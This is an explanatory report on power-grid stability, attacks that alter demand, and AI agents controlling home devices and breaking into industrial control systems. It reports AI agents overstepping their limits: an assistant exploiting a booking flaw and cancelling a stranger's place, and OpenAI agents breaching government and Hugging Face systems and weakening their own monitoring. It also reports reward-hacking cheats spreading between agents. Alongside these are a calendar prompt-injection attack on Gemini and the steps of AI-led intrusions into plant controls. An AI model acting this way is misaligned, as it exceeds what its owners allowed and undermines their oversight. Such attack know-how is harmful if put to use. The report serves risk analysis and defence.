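When a grid suddenly falls short of power, its frequency starts to fall at P × f / (2 × E) Hz per second, where P is the missing power in GW, f is the normal frequency in Hz, and E is the grid's inertia, measured as stored energy in GW-seconds. Suppose demand rises by 1 GW on a 50 Hz grid whose generators store 100 GW-seconds. Frequency starts to fall at 1 × 50 / (2 × 100), or 0.25 Hz per second. In Britain and the Nordic countries, load shedding begins at 48.8 Hz, which is 1.2 Hz below normal. If nothing responded, frequency would reach that level in about five seconds.

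Grid operators use the same formula. NESO, which runs Britain's grid, plans for a sudden loss of 1,800 MW of supply and a maximum frequency change of 0.5 Hz per second (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, 2025). That requires 90 GW-seconds of stored energy. NESO adds another 12 GW-seconds because a power station that disconnects takes its own stored energy with it, which brings the minimum to 102. A surge in demand from household devices leaves every generator connected, so on a grid with 102 GW-seconds, an extra 1,800 MW of demand would lower frequency at 0.44 Hz per second, slightly below the 0.5 Hz limit.

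Reserves start to act within those first seconds. If their output rises steadily from zero to the full 1 GW, the shortage averages 0.5 GW during the rise, and how low the frequency falls depends on how long the rise takes.

| Time for reserves to reach 1 GW | Lowest frequency after losing 1 GW |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 49.75 Hz |
| 5 seconds | 49.38 Hz |
| 10 seconds | 48.75 Hz, so load shedding begins first |

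The amount of reserve matters as much as its speed. If the reserves reach only 800 MW, the 200 MW shortage keeps lowering frequency by 0.05 Hz every second. Even if the reserves took only two seconds to respond, the grid would reach 48.8 Hz after about 20 seconds. This calculation ignores that many motors draw less power as frequency falls, which would slow the decline somewhat.

### Simulated limits for Great Britain

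Maksud and Lakshminarayana (2025), in *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids*, looked for the smallest sudden rise in demand that would breach each of Britain's frequency limits. They used NESO's published 36-zone model, with about 40 GW of demand, and tested different increases in a zone near London. They then added 500 MW of batteries, split equally between two services that NESO buys to correct frequency.

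| Frequency limit | Rise in demand, no batteries | Rise in demand, 500 MW of batteries |
|---|---|---|
| 49.8 Hz, bottom of the normal range | 660 MW | 881 MW |
| 49.5 Hz, legal limit | 900 MW | 1,174 MW |
| 48.8 Hz, start of load shedding | 1,027 MW | 1,541 MW |

Without batteries, a 2.6% rise in national demand was enough to start disconnecting customers. An extra 900 MW of demand caused a harmless dip, in which frequency fell to 49.49 Hz after 13 seconds and then recovered. Only 127 MW more led to load shedding, with frequency reaching 48.8 Hz after 108 seconds. Such a slow decline suggests that the model's power stations had almost enough spare capacity, as in the 800 MW example above.

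Each megawatt of batteries raised the load-shedding threshold by about a megawatt, from 1,431 MW with 400 MW of batteries to 1,633 MW with 600 MW. The choice of service made a large difference for smaller disturbances. Batteries that reach full power when frequency is 0.2 Hz from normal kept it above 49.8 Hz for any rise in demand below 1,027 MW, compared with 679 MW for batteries that reach full power only at 0.5 Hz from normal. The load-shedding threshold was 1,541 MW with either service, presumably because the batteries were already at full power by then in both cases.

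At each threshold in the table, the relays cut off 5% of demand, or about 2 GW, and frequency settled between 49.4 and 49.9 Hz without a blackout.

These thresholds can be used to estimate roughly how many devices an attack would need. By the earlier estimate, 100,000 water heaters could add 368 MW in mid-afternoon, so triggering load shedding would take about 280,000 heaters without the batteries and 420,000 with them. The UK government's proposed security duties would apply to companies that control at least 300 MW. One company with 300 MW could not push the modelled grid out of its normal range, but three could if they switched everything they control at the same time.

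The model differs from the real grid in some ways that understate the effect of a surge and others that overstate it. It uses NESO's planning data for 2013 and gives every conventional generator the same inertia relative to its size. Maksud and Lakshminarayana label their rates of change as fractions of normal frequency per second, but the rates fit the other results only if they are in Hz per second. In those units, they imply about 134 GW-seconds of stored energy, more than the 120 that NESO has used as its minimum. A real surge at a time of low inertia would therefore lower frequency faster than in the model. But NESO had about 2,000 MW of fast response under contract at any time in early 2025, four times the battery capacity in the model, although some of it was probably meant to correct high frequency.

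Concentrating the surge in one zone also makes the largest case hard to achieve, because 1,541 MW is 42% of that zone's normal demand. Location had little effect on the lowest frequency, which was still about 49.8 Hz when the researchers moved an 881 MW surge to four other zones. But the fastest recorded rate of change varied with location, from 0.05 to 0.18 Hz per second. Many small generators disconnect when frequency changes quickly, because a rapid change can mean that a fault has cut them off from the main grid. Britain's old limit for such changes was 0.125 Hz per second, and a national programme has been raising it to 0.5 or 1. Any generator that still had the old setting could disconnect during a surge and deepen the shortage. The published results cover only frequency, so they don't show whether lines would overload.

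The grid handled the same surge much better when it was spread over a few seconds. When the researchers added 881 MW in three steps over five seconds, frequency stayed within the normal range. With 1,541 MW, load shedding began after 85 seconds instead of 28. That gives operators about another minute to act but does not reduce the shortage.

NESO's estimates of risk cover a narrower set of events. With a minimum inertia of 102 GW-seconds and an extra 200 MW of fast response, NESO expects the frequency to fall to 48.8 Hz about once in 30 years. The lower minimum would save about £96 million a year. Ofgem, the energy regulator, put the change on hold in December because NESO had not given enough detail about its assumptions (*Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2025). NESO has since restated its case in a supplementary report.

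NESO calculated those odds from a list of single faults and from statistics on faults that happen together, so the odds do not measure the risk from fleets of devices that switch at once. Keith Bell, the engineering professor who reviewed the work for Ofgem, recommended a deeper study of how smart tariffs affect frequency. Britain began producing these yearly assessments after August 2019, when a fall in frequency disconnected more than a million customers for nearly an hour, according to UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026).

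### Larger losses on the Nordic grid

On 26 April 2023, the Nordic grid lost at least 2,130 MW within about half a second, when its operators were prepared to lose 1,400 MW at that moment. Even so, the fall in frequency cut off no customers, according to *Driftstörningen den 26 april 2023* (2023), the incident report by the Swedish grid operator, Svenska kraftnät.

During maintenance at a substation north of Stockholm, staff opened the wrong switch while current was flowing through it. An electric arc formed, and two unrelated faults in the protection equipment let the short circuit continue for seven seconds. Voltage around Stockholm dropped so low that two reactors at the Forsmark nuclear plant disconnected.

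The Nordic generators stored 191 GW-seconds at the time, so by the formula, frequency should have started falling at 0.28 Hz per second. Without any response, load shedding would have begun in a little over four seconds. Instead, frequency levelled off at 49.3 Hz after eight seconds. The grid had 1,450 MW of reserve for disturbances and another 600 MW for everyday corrections. Direct-current cables automatically contributed about 600 MW more, and standby plants, including gas turbines, added 700 MW. Twelve minutes after the fault, frequency was steadily above 49.9 Hz, and operators still had offers of about 7,600 MW available.

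Some of this was luck. Svenska kraftnät describes conditions that morning as favourable because the main lines had plenty of spare capacity. Low voltage had also reduced demand before the reactors disconnected, so the shortage was smaller. However, the grid managed without its fastest reserve, which operators had not bought for that morning because they forecast enough inertia.

Earlier incidents show that the size of a loss only loosely predicts how far frequency falls. Myrén and colleagues report that frequency fell to 49.36 Hz in 2011, when a Swedish nuclear plant supplying 1,400 MW disconnected. In February 2023, a fault reversed the flow on the NordLink cable between Norway and Germany, which changed the balance by 1,675 MW, and frequency fell to 49.41 Hz. The loss in April 2023 was about 50% larger than the one in 2011, yet frequency fell only 0.06 Hz further. The April loss also exceeded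 all the flexible capacity that Myrén and colleagues estimated for Sweden in 2025. However, an attack using that capacity on a summer night with little inertia might lower frequency more.

The incident did disrupt trains, traffic lights and broadcasting in the Stockholm region, but the cause was low voltage rather than low frequency. A grid with ample power reserves can still fail if its voltage gets out of control, as happened in Spain and Portugal two years later.

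### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the European investigation, attributes the blackout in mainland Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 to a combination of technical weaknesses, above all in voltage control. Neither AI nor an attack caused it. Balkan Green Energy News' *Spain voltage control insufficient April blackout* (2025) reported that a Spanish government committee had ruled out a cyberattack within two months.

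Voltage depends partly on reactive power, the part of the electrical flow that moves back and forth in every cycle without delivering energy. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long lines supply reactive power when they carry little current, so voltage tends to be high on a lightly loaded grid.

In the half hour before the blackout, power twice swung back and forth across the grid. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, which left each line carrying less and pushed voltage up. Shortly after 12:32, large wind and solar plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*. Spanish rules required these plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. As their output fell, they absorbed less,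 and voltage rose further. Plants then began to disconnect to protect their equipment.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW disconnects near Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW begins to disconnect across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
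| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects |

Every plant that disconnected had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss raised the voltage and caused the next. Including smaller losses, more than 2.5 GW of generation disconnected within about 80 seconds. Digital Substation, a trade publication, reports that the blackout cut off 25.6 GW of demand in Spain and 5.9 GW in Portugal. Restoring supply took up to 16 hours.

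Rooftop solar panels made matters worse by disconnecting together, a risk that Germany's 50.2 Hz rule had also created. Their inverters disconnect when voltage passes a limit, and data from two manufacturers show them doing so as voltage rose on the main grid. The homes underneath then drew their power from the grid instead. Partly for this reason, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW in the first minute. Neither the national operator nor the local network companies could see or control most of these small systems. The investigation could only estimate how much solar power was lost, so it is uncertain how much the panels contributed. Still, household equipment responded in the same way during a real blackout without anyone sending it a command.

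Spain's shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had disconnected some of the rest minutes earlier, when the swings pushed voltage down. They had to switch each reactor by hand and had no time to do so during the collapse. On the Swedish grid in 2023, automatic controls switched similar equipment 25 times in about five seconds to raise voltage, then another 35 times in eight seconds, mostly to lower it. The controls overshot badly, briefly raising voltage on lines rated at 400 kV to about 465 kV, but then corrected it.

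Spain's grid also had little voltage margin. Its 400 kV lines were allowed to run at up to 435 kV, while most of Europe stops at 420 kV, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some disconnected below the required level or without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. Digital Substation reports that at least ten disconnections broke the rules. Several conventional power stations also absorbed less reactive power than they should have.

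Load shedding worked as designed but did not help. Frequency fell to 48 Hz, according to Carbon Brief, and relays disconnected customers in Spain and Portugal. Load shedding is meant for a grid that is simply short of power. In Spain, high voltage caused the shortage, and load shedding does not reduce voltage. It may even have raised the voltage further, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded. More inertia would not have prevented the blackout either. UKERC quotes the investigators' finding that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step "even with significantly higher inertia values".

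The size of a power loss in megawatts is not enough to judge its danger. The 2.5 GW lost before the separation was less than the 3 GW reserve that the European grid keeps, and the Spanish grid had met the N-1 rule that morning. By the frequency calculation, Europe should have absorbed the loss. Most simulations of attacks through home devices test frequency or overloaded lines. Shekari and colleagues found collapses caused by low voltage, but high voltage has been studied much less, even though rooftop inverters and batteries can affect voltage directly.

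The investigators recommended that shunt reactors be controlled automatically, that generators respond to voltage, and that small solar systems stay connected through brief voltage spikes. They also want emergency plans to cover fast voltage changes. The technology for all of this exists, but Power Magazine notes that the recommendations are voluntary.

### A simulated cascade from data centres

A simulation from July 2026 seems to show a grid that can absorb very little sudden change. *Bit2Watt* (Ji, Pan and Xu, 2026) studies a customer who rents processors in a data centre and makes their power use rise and fall rapidly. In one test on a modified model of the European transmission network, with 9,241 junctions, a disturbance equal to 2% of demand disconnected 1,238 lines in 13 stages and left 81% of demand without power.

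This closely resembles the cascade Soltan and colleagues simulated for Poland and probably has the same weakness. For this test, Ji and colleagues describe no delay before an overloaded line disconnects, no load shedding and no response from power stations, and they do not report whether the model met the N-1 rule beforehand. They count the cascade in stages rather than seconds, which suggests that the program removed every overloaded line at once and then recalculated the flows. Huang and colleagues had already shown how much such shortcuts can exaggerate a cascade. Ji and colleagues do account for relay delays elsewhere, noting that a relay in a data centre takes about two seconds to act when current doubles. Applying similar delays to the transmission lines would have made the 81% figure much more informative.

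On a grid with 300 GW of demand, a 2% disturbance would be 6 GW, twice Europe's reserve. The largest power swing the researchers measured from an A100, a common data-centre processor, was 215 W, so a customer would need about 28 million of them changing their power draw at the same time. Newer processors draw several times as much power, but the customer would still need millions of them.

The evidence for local damage is better. Ji and colleagues simulated a 1 MW network that drew half its power from solar panels and similar sources. Manipulating 400 processors distorted the current more than standards allow, and manipulating 900 made the network unacceptably unstable. The researchers assumed that all the processors would change power at exactly the same moment. They also built a small test network with six processors, a solar inverter and household appliances. The computers' power supplies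 absorbed much of the fastest variation, but the backup power unit turned some of it into slower disturbances that reached the supply. An attack like this could plausibly trip equipment in or near a data centre. The claim that it could cause a continental blackout rests on the one simplified simulation.

Data centres have already caused large sudden changes in demand without any attacker. Ji and colleagues cite an incident in Virginia in July 2024, when a fault on the transmission network led data centres to switch to backup power almost at once to protect their computers. Together they removed demand on the scale of gigawatts. A fleet of home devices switching off together would cause the same problem for the grid, but would involve far more owners. In a review for Ofgem, Bell stressed the need to manage this risk in Britain too, including when such large loads all reconnect.

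## Whether AI agents issue harmful commands to devices

Simulations of grid attacks usually assume that someone has already switched the devices. When an AI agent controls them, a harmful command could come from an outsider manipulating the agent, from a mistake, or from overreach, in which the agent pursues its owner's goal by means nobody approved. Researchers have demonstrated manipulation in a real flat and measured mistakes in simulated homes. The best-documented overreach took place on computer networks and moved no physical equipment.

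### The calendar invitation that started a boiler

In 2025, three security researchers used calendar invitations to make assistants running on Google's Gemini model open the windows, start the boiler and control the lights in a flat in Tel Aviv. They used only their own accounts (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025, *Invitation Is All You Need!*). Wired's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) reports that the "windows" were smart shutters covering four windows, which all rolled up together.

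The attack exploited the way Gemini divides its work between a central model, which talks to the user and plans each task, and specialised agents, which handle the calendar, email or home devices. Google had tried to keep these agents apart by letting only the central model start one and keeping each agent's working material private. But an agent has to report its results, so when the user asked about the week's events, the calendar agent passed a list of titles to the central model. One title contained planted instructions to wait for an ordinary reply before using the home controls. Gemini followed them as if they had come from the user, and the shutters opened when the user thanked the assistant.

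The planted text was in plain English, and the attacker needed only the victim's email address. Whether the attack would have worked on a stranger is disputed. Google's Andy Wen told Wired that the researchers had changed the default setting for who can add events to a calendar. The researchers replied that they carried out some attacks through email subjects and document titles instead. Their reply doesn't settle the question for home devices, because the paper lists calendar invitations as the only route to the windows, boiler and lights.

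Three of the 14 scenarios involved home controls. Others included reading abuse aloud, deleting calendar events, starting a video call and leaking emails. Nassi and colleagues scored each threat by its potential harm and how easily an attacker could carry it out, and rated 73% high or critical. In their detailed list, ten of the 14 (71%) are in that range. The 73% figure may count the video call twice, since they triggered it in two ways.

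The ratings reflect how easy the attacks were more than how physically dangerous they were. The researchers rated opening the windows as critical, mostly because someone could photograph the resident, although a burglar might also get in. They rated starting the boiler as high, but classed its effect on the home as negligible.

The researchers reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google then required users to confirm more sensitive actions, including device control, and added filters for malicious instructions and suspicious links. It tested the fixes by rerunning the researchers' prompts, along with many variations. Wen said that no malicious hacker had used the flaws and that prompt injection was "exceedingly rare" in the real world.

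Nassi and colleagues estimated that the defences they recommended would lower the risk from the windows to medium and from the boiler and lights to low, leaving no threat above medium. They assumed that an attacker would then need expertise in AI, a cluster of processors and several months of preparation. They did not test these risk estimates by attacking the assistant with the defences in place.

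The estimate also rests on a narrow margin. The researchers judged how likely an attack was by averaging six factors, each scored from 0 to 3. With the defences, the scores were 1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, an average of 1.17, just under the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". One more point on any factor would have made an attack "moderately likely" and returned the windows to high risk. An extra point is plausible in 2026, when an attacker can ask a capable AI model to write and test new versions of the planted text.

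Google's tests covered the published 2025 invitation attack and variations on it. They are good evidence that the original attack no longer works, but they don't measure how well Gemini for Home or Alexa+ would resist an attack designed to get past their current defences.

### Mistakes in simulated homes

An assistant can also send a wrong command without any attacker. In *HomeBench*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) built 100 simulated homes, each with at least 47 devices, and used an AI model to write more than 170,000 instructions for them. Some instructions were invalid because they named a device or function that the home lacked, and the correct response to these was an error code. A model succeeded on an instruction only if it handled every part correctly.

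The researchers tested 13 models, first with only a description of the home and then with four worked examples added. The table gives success rates for two OpenAI models, including o3-mini, which did best overall.

| Type of instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o with examples | o3-mini with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, one device | 47% | 74% | 84% |
| Invalid, one device | 79% | 87% | 88% |
| Valid, several devices | 14% | 46% | 58% |
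| Invalid, several devices | 0% | 62% | 64% |
| Partly valid, several devices | 2% | 23% | 38% |
| All instructions | 48% | 67% | 74% |

GPT-4o's score of zero on invalid instructions for several devices is less alarming than it looks, because it probably came from answers in the wrong form, such as one error code for the whole instruction when the test expected one for each part. The test included only 97 of these instructions, which covered 2.3 devices on average. A model that catches 79% of invalid requests one at a time should catch all of them in about 58% of such instructions (0.79^2.3), and GPT-4o scored close to that once it was given examples.

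The difficulty with long instructions is more fundamental, because the chance of an error grows with each device. Partly valid instructions covered about six devices on average, so even a model that handled each device correctly 95% of the time would get something wrong in more than a quarter of these instructions. A request to "get the house ready for the night" may involve about six changes at once.

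A failure on HomeBench can be harmless. A model fails if it does nothing, refuses a valid request or operates the wrong device, and only the last of these could turn on an oven or unlock a door by mistake. GPT-4o was better at rejecting invalid instructions than at carrying out valid ones, which suggests that many of its failures were harmless refusals. The much smaller LLaMA3-8B correctly carried out 47% of valid instructions for one device, the same as GPT-4o, but it correctly rejected fewer than 1% of the invalid ones, so it presumably tried to operate something in most of those cases.

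This weakness would matter more if manufacturers ran small models inside the home. *SCENIC* (2026), a paper about generating device commands, notes that recent assistants still depend on large cloud models, but researchers are studying smaller alternatives. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (2026) uses HomeBench to test models after pruning, which removes parts of a model to reduce the computing power it needs.

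The HomeBench scores are too old to use as failure rates for today's assistants, because the tested models date from 2024 and early 2025 and current ones are far more capable. Results still varied widely between models in 2026 tests by Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, which suggests that the choice of model can matter a lot. Households usually have little say in which model their assistant uses.

### Agents that go further than their owners asked

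Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes an Australian man who asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, it found that the booking system let customers cancel each other's places, and it removed a stranger. The assistant chose a method its owner had not authorised, although it had understood the request and nobody had planted instructions.

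OpenAI has published more serious cases involving its own agents. By mid-October there were 19, most of them from May or June (Fortune, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). The best known involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised because its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation in June, during internal training and evaluation. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that an agent had reached both public and non-public files on a portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI took months to disclose the breach, which the prime minister called "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*, 2026).

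In another case, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and datasets, during an internal evaluation. The company learned of the breach a week later, according to Fortune (2026). In October, OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

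In these cases, the agents reached files, accounts and computer systems but operated no physical equipment, such as heaters, valves or breakers. OpenAI's agents also worked in conditions unlike those in a home, since they could explore networks and write code, often while attempting hard tasks in training or tests. An assistant that can only choose from a fixed list of device functions has fewer ways to exceed its instructions.

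An AI agent could cause trouble without breaking into anything, though. If a household tells its assistant to keep the electricity bill below a certain amount, the assistant could use the permissions it already has to turn off the heating while a frail relative is asleep. If someone asks it to stop an alarm from beeping, it might disable the leak sensor that triggered the alarm. These examples are hypothetical, but they involve the same kind of choice as the fitness booking.

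Slow detection matters in homes too, because a house can become dangerously cold in a day, and OpenAI took a week to notice one of its agents' most serious breaches. Residents see only the effects of an agent's commands, and may notice them late if they are asleep or away. Monitoring may also be getting harder. According to a September article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI found that the written reasoning of its Astra model reveals substantially less about possible misbehaviour than its predecessor's did.

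### From one bad command to thousands at once

Mistaken commands hardly affect a grid unless many of them coincide. If a million assistants each wrongly turned on a 5 kW water heater for two hours once a year, at random times, about 230 heaters would be on by mistake at any moment, using a little over 1 MW. If a faulty update instead made a tenth of the assistants turn on their heaters at 7 a.m. on the same day, demand would jump by 500 MW, even though there would be only a tenth as many mistakes.

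An attacker can easily repeat this manipulation on many victims but would struggle to make the attacks take effect at the same time. Nassi and colleagues point out that an attacker can reach more victims simply by sending more invitations, and they argue that planted text could also spread itself through victims' email contacts. But each attack depends on someone speaking to the assistant. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), which analyses the video-call version of the attack, notes that the planted text takes effect when the user asks about their calendar, and that even this is not guaranteed. In that version, the attacker also has no way to send further commands.

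If 100,000 homes with 5 kW boilers fell for such an attack at random moments over a 16-hour day, demand would rise by about 0.5 MW a minute. Grid operators handle much faster changes every morning. This random timing would protect the grid less if commands included a scheduled start time, or if assistants began to act on incoming messages without waiting for the user, which Nassi and colleagues expect attackers to exploit.

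Bad behaviour could also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test no correct program could pass. They were instructed not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code designed to pass the faulty test anyway. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

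| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Working alone, told that code passing the visible tests is accepted | 44% |
| Saw only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| Saw a teammate's cheat, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |

Agents that rarely cheated on their own nearly always cheated after seeing a cheat succeed. Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. The AI reviewer approved just one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw the cheat in the shared record still cheated.

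Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%. The effect did not appear on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

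Most of this does not apply to separate households. The cheating spread because agents read one another's work, and an assistant in one home normally cannot see what the assistant next door has done. The 94% is therefore not the chance that one faulty home assistant would corrupt another. The effect also weakened when agents shared less. When a new agent received only the written notes of one that had seen an accepted cheat, it cheated on the next problem 39% of the time, compared with 32% when the earlier agent had seen no cheat.

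Vaid's result for agents that had no contact with each other is more relevant to homes. Adding a single sentence explaining how the system accepted work raised cheating from about 6% to 44%, even though the sentence contained no instruction to cheat. Home assistant companies also give every copy of an assistant the same background instructions, so a small change to that text could alter behaviour in millions of homes in ways the company might not foresee.

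Some home agents might share records in future. An aggregator could give its agents a common memory of which heating schedules saved the most money, or households could let their assistants copy routines from a public library. If the top-rated routine saved money by ignoring a temperature limit, many assistants might adopt it. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes something similar in a Google DeepMind test. One agent found a flaw in the program that checked mathematical proofs. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

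Evidence from real incidents is harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents used a hidden message board to coordinate the Hugging Face attack, and bad behaviour seems to have spread through it. But Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* cautions that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been unusually easy to influence. Vaid's controlled comparisons largely avoid this problem because the agents received the same kind of task and differed only in what they saw. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the tasks were programming problems, which are very different from controlling a home's heating.

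Models behave differently, so a fault in one would affect fewer homes in a country that uses several assistants. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, never cheated in Vaid's tests, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But models from different companies can share a weakness. The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn told Scientific American that similar overreach is appearing in models from several developers, despite their strong financial reasons to prevent it.

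Assistants that share a weakness may still fail at different times. Two companies' assistants might both be prone to ignoring a temperature limit, but do so on different days in different homes. Something would have to synchronize the failures, such as an update that reaches every home overnight, a scheduled start, or an electricity tariff that drops at a fixed time.

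## Whether an AI agent can get from ordinary networks into industrial controls

An intruder can also attack a plant's own controls over a network. The intruder usually has to break into the company's office network, cross into the network that runs the plant, learn to communicate with the controllers, and then hold the process in a harmful state long enough to cause damage.

Sceptics argue that the last steps of an attack are the hardest. After entering a network, an attacker must still work out how to cause a chosen physical effect, knowledge of one plant may be useless at the next, and safety systems intervene when a process exceeds safe limits. In 2026, several teams tested how well AI agents handle these steps.

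### Through the office network

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. One range, Cooling Tower, represents an industrial plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April. The Decoder reported that the model stalled among the ordinary office computers, before reaching the industrial controls, so the test could not show how it would have handled them.

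AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model was the first to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts. Both networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. Actions that would have set off an alarm on a real network had no consequences.

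The lack of alarms matters when interpreting a 30% success rate because an attacker who can fail without consequences can try again. Five independent attempts at 30% each would succeed at least once about 83% of the time (1 − 0.7^5). On a network with working alarms, defenders might stop the attacker after the first failure.

AISI then built a company network, called Zero Energy, that was much harder to break into, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network, and that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The median run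 took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Despite its name, Zero Energy has no power plant in it. It is relevant to industry because Mythos Preview had stalled in an office network in April, and by November models could get through a well-protected one. The result is limited because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

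### Booz Allen's model factory

The US consulting firm Booz Allen ran the fullest published test of the whole route from ordinary networks into industrial controls, using a stand-in for a manufacturing plant that it built in a laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia. *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a network of hundreds of office and industrial devices, including real controllers, sensors, a motor drive, a robotic arm and the software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. Booz Allen divided the network into layered zones, as a working factory would. It told the AI models where each part of the network began and ended, but gave them no engineering documents or guidance on industrial equipment.

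The models met all eight objectives Booz Allen set. They mapped the network, matched equipment to known weaknesses, wrote working attack programs and crossed into the production systems. In the final test, a model found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. In the fastest run Booz Allen reported, a model went from a breach of the outer perimeter to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Townsend (2026) gives the same figure in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*.

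The laboratory had firewalls, separated zones and security software on individual machines. These slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often changed methods or found another route. One controller also rejected a stop command at first, and in another run, a local setting on the equipment prevented a model from starting a motor remotely.

Separate zones did not contain the models partly because a single gateway kept open, already approved connections to 14 industrial devices in two production areas, including every programmable controller the model had found. Whoever controlled the gateway could reach all 14 at once. The model identified that it could send these controllers real commands and also make the operators' screens show false readings. Operators who trusted the screens would then have had no reason to intervene.

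Booz Allen's models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal commands, as a skilled engineer could have. The difference was speed, because one run combined work that had previously taken several specialists days. A plant that had replaced its default passwords would have been harder to attack, but the tests do not show how much harder.

The laboratory test also left out the consequences of a mistake. A real attacker who stops the wrong machine may alert the staff, who can switch to manual control or disconnect the network. Booz Allen required the models to wait for human approval before anything physical happened, so their pause before moving the arm doesn't show that they were unable to continue. Moving an arm is also a much simpler goal than, for example, overheating a chemical reactor while its control system is cooling it. The result of eight objectives out of eight doesn't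 measure the success rate over repeated attempts.

### Turning access into a physical effect

In *PLCBench*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested the sceptics' main point directly by giving AI agents network access to a controller and checking whether the agents could force a physical process into a harmful state and keep it there. They connected each of four commercial controllers, all from different manufacturers, to four processes ranging from a single water tank to four linked tanks. The controllers were real and ran real control programs, but a computer simulated the tanks and heaters.

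Each agent received the controller's network address, a description of the process, limited readings from the process, and the goal. It was not told how to communicate with that model of controller or which of the controller's stored values affected the process. It had up to 100 actions and one hour. Five AI models attempted each of the 16 combinations three times, for 240 runs in total.

| Stage | Runs that reached it |
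|---|---|
| Found the controller's service | 191 |
| Read data from the controller | 142 |
| Changed a stored value | 141 |
| Changed a value used to control the process | 137 |
| Kept the process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 |
| Held the full harmful state for 30 seconds | 75 |

Access alone is not enough, as the sceptics argue. In 62 runs, the agent changed a relevant value but failed to hold the harmful state, because the control program kept correcting the process or because one change disturbed another part of it. The four linked tanks were the hardest. The agent had to keep one tank nearly full and another about half full, and it succeeded in only 11 of the 33 runs that reached the relevant controls, compared with 25 of 34 for the single tank.

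The best model, OpenAI's GPT 5.5, was much more likely to turn access into an effect. It changed a relevant value in 40 of its 48 runs and succeeded in 38 of those. The other four models together changed a relevant value in 97 runs and succeeded in 37 of them. GPT 5.5 is itself well behind the models that AISI tested in November, so the average across all 240 runs probably understates what a current agent could do.

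When Zhou and colleagues gave the agents more detailed readings from the process, the share of runs that went from a relevant change to the full harmful state rose from 44% to 64%. An intruder who can read the operators' screens in a real plant may have similar information.

The safety point is the least tested of the sceptics' three. The protections in the simulated processes had gaps. In the single-tank test, for example, the water level became harmful at 85% of capacity, but the program did not force it down until 90%. An agent could hold the tank between those levels without triggering the response. In another process, the response to a high water level changed the inlet and drain but left the heater on.

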